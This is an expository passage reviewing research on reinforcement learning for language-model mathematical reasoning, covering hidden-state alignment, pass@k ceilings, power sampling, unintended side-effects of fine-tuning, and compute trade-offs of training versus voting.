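Reinforcement learning doesn't have to trust the majority if the correct answers are available. In Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Makes Might*, a program checks each trace against the known answer, as in standard training for mathematical reasoning. Their addition, Hidden-Align, acts on the last hidden state before the output head, at the token just before the model starts to write its final answer. At that point, the states of different correct traces for the same problem are already similar, with an average cosine of about 0.84. The method pushes them closer together by adding a small term to the training loss:

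$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + 0.001\,\big(1 - \overline{\cos(h_i, h_j)}\big),$$

where the bar means the average over all pairs of correct traces for one problem. The idea is that the model should reach the same state whichever correct route it took.

Across eight mathematics benchmarks, this raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 52.0 percent with reinforcement learning alone to 58.2 percent. The 1.7B and 14B models gained 3.8 and 5.4 points.

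On one geometry problem, whose answer is 104, the 4B model got 11 of 32 samples right after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 8 samples gave the wrong answer 291. With Hidden-Align, 26 of 32 were right. *Right Makes Might* presents this as a model that knows the answer but doesn't act on it. Voting would have picked 104 in both cases, so on this problem the extra training made a single sample more reliable but didn't change the voted answer.

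Aligning the logits instead of the hidden states gave almost no gain. On four of the benchmarks, average accuracy was 41.7 percent with reinforcement learning alone, 42.6 with aligned logits and 49.7 with aligned hidden states. The gap between the two alignment methods probably arises because their losses emphasise different directions. A cosine over 150,000 logits depends heavily on tokens that have nothing to do with the answer. The gap doesn't mean that the hidden states contain information the output head can't use, because the logits are a fixed function of those states, and states that point in exactly the same direction give the same logits.

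The result also needs replication. Halving the weight of the added term cut the gain on those four benchmarks from 7.9 to 2.0 points, and multiplying the weight by five left the model worse than before. Training with a loss that pushes all the states apart, the opposite of the proposed method, still produced a gain of 3.5 points. Several tests have only about 30 problems, and the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run.

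### New ability or easier sampling

Reinforcement learning makes models better at reasoning problems, but researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verified answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ samples is right. The trained models scored higher when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 samples.

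A model can guess a number by luck if it has enough attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the traces behind the right answers to the hardest GSM8K problems. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one trace was valid. They conclude that the training makes existing solutions easier to sample and narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, added new ways of reasoning.

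If the base model already has the ability, better sampling should bring it out. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing whole traces with probability proportional to $p(\text{trace})^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the base model's probability and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. Lowering the temperature is different because it sharpens one token at a time, as *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains.

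Suppose a model begins with A 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent of the time. After A it always continues in the same way, and after B it picks evenly among six continuations. Raising the first token's probabilities to the fourth power favours B by 84 to 16, but doing the same to the probabilities of complete traces favours A by 98 to 2, because the trace through A has a probability of 40 percent and each trace through B has only 10. If all six B traces ended in the same answer, a vote would favour B, because it adds their probabilities together.

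Karan and Du reported results comparable to reinforcement learning without any training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much smaller gains. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning and compared it with the base model under several sampling methods. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the base model's score from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4. On AIME problems, power sampling did no better than greedy decoding. The token limit may have lowered its AIME score, since it cut off 22 percent of power sampling's answers, compared with 12 percent for ordinary sampling.

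Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the text but used the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed, about 4 percent of the time. On 120 AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, close to the trained model's 19.3 percent. Using the base model's first choice at those points helped much less, so making sampling less random doesn't explain the gain.

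The trained model always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2 percent. This single token produced about a third of the gain from the weight update, without a second model.

These results support a position between the two sides. The base model can write nearly all of a good solution, but at a few points it gives the wrong continuation a higher probability than the right one, and sharpening its probabilities can't correct those errors. The substitution method also solved more problems within 256 attempts than the trained model did (67.5 against 61.4 percent), which fits the finding that reinforcement learning narrows the range of solutions a model generates. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a suitable sequence of problems can extend a model's reasoning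 beyond that of its base model.

Whether one correct answer in 256 counts as an ability depends partly on the definition. Only someone with an answer key or a program that tests solutions can find that answer, since a vote would discard it. Making a rare correct answer common therefore helps most users, even if it doesn't teach the model a new skill. The evidence for a fixed ceiling comes mostly from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle what longer training of larger models can add.

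### What else changes

A model can generalise less from facts learned through a weight update than from the same facts in a prompt. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models the same invented facts either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The models were generally better at reversing a relation or drawing a logical conclusion when the facts were in the prompt. This matches the reversal curse, though fine-tuned models did sometimes generalise to reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data also included conclusions that a model had drawn from facts in its prompt.

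An update's effects can also spread much further than intended. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a system to look for such changes. It gives the original and altered models the same prompts, and a language model proposes a description of how their answers differ. Another language model then tries to tell from that description which model wrote new answers. The system keeps only descriptions that pass a statistical test.

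The largest changes came from reasoning distillation, in which Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. On prompts about personality and values, 108 of 135 proposed differences passed the test. The distilled model reasoned step by step, as intended, but it was also more likely to reject harm and deception and to describe itself as an AI without personal goals. These other changes may be welcome, but they weren't the aim of the training. They probably came from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained on human feedback.

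Smaller interventions had odder effects. After the researchers directly edited the weights of Llama 3 8B to change ten facts, including one about Tirana, the Albanian capital, the model brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers. A standard test based on Yes or No answers showed almost no change. Another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, showed no detectable change on the personality prompts but more often gave blank or wrong answers about other people and things.

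The method finds only the differences that its prompts bring out, so it can miss rare failures. Even a test of the trained skill can miss a fault if it covers only one kind of text. For example, the authorship training inverted a model's answers on chat messages, and a test that used only other kinds of text could have missed this.

Training can also weaken the effects of earlier training. In Africa and Mani's experiments, the average score on a test of compliance with harmful requests rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Forgetting isn't inevitable, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on other mathematics benchmarks after test-time reinforcement learning on just one. But it is a practical concern when self-training continues for a long time, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* adds a cache to its training method to reduce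 forgetting.

A developer can undo a bad prompt by deleting it. Undoing a weight update requires a copy of the old weights, or a LoRA update that the developer has kept separate from the base weights. Neither helps much once later training has built on the change, because reverting it also discards the later improvements.

### What traces and votes cost

Leaving the weights alone avoids these risks but takes more computation per question. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME experiments, traces averaged 3,248 tokens for the base model and 6,504 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. A vote over 64 traces from the trained model would therefore take about 416,000 tokens per question. Power sampling is also slow because it keeps rewriting parts of its traces. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sample Where You Struggle* that it often does this at points where the model has hardly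 any alternatives. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a method that is 7 to 40 times faster.

Training instead takes a lot of computation up front. For the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem in each of 80 passes, or 153,600 answers in all. Voting once on the same problems takes 1,920. If the trained model then needs one answer where the old one needed 64, it saves 63 per question, and the savings match the initial sampling after about 2,400 further questions. Counting the computation for the weight updates would raise that number, and the calculation assumes that the gain carries over to new questions.
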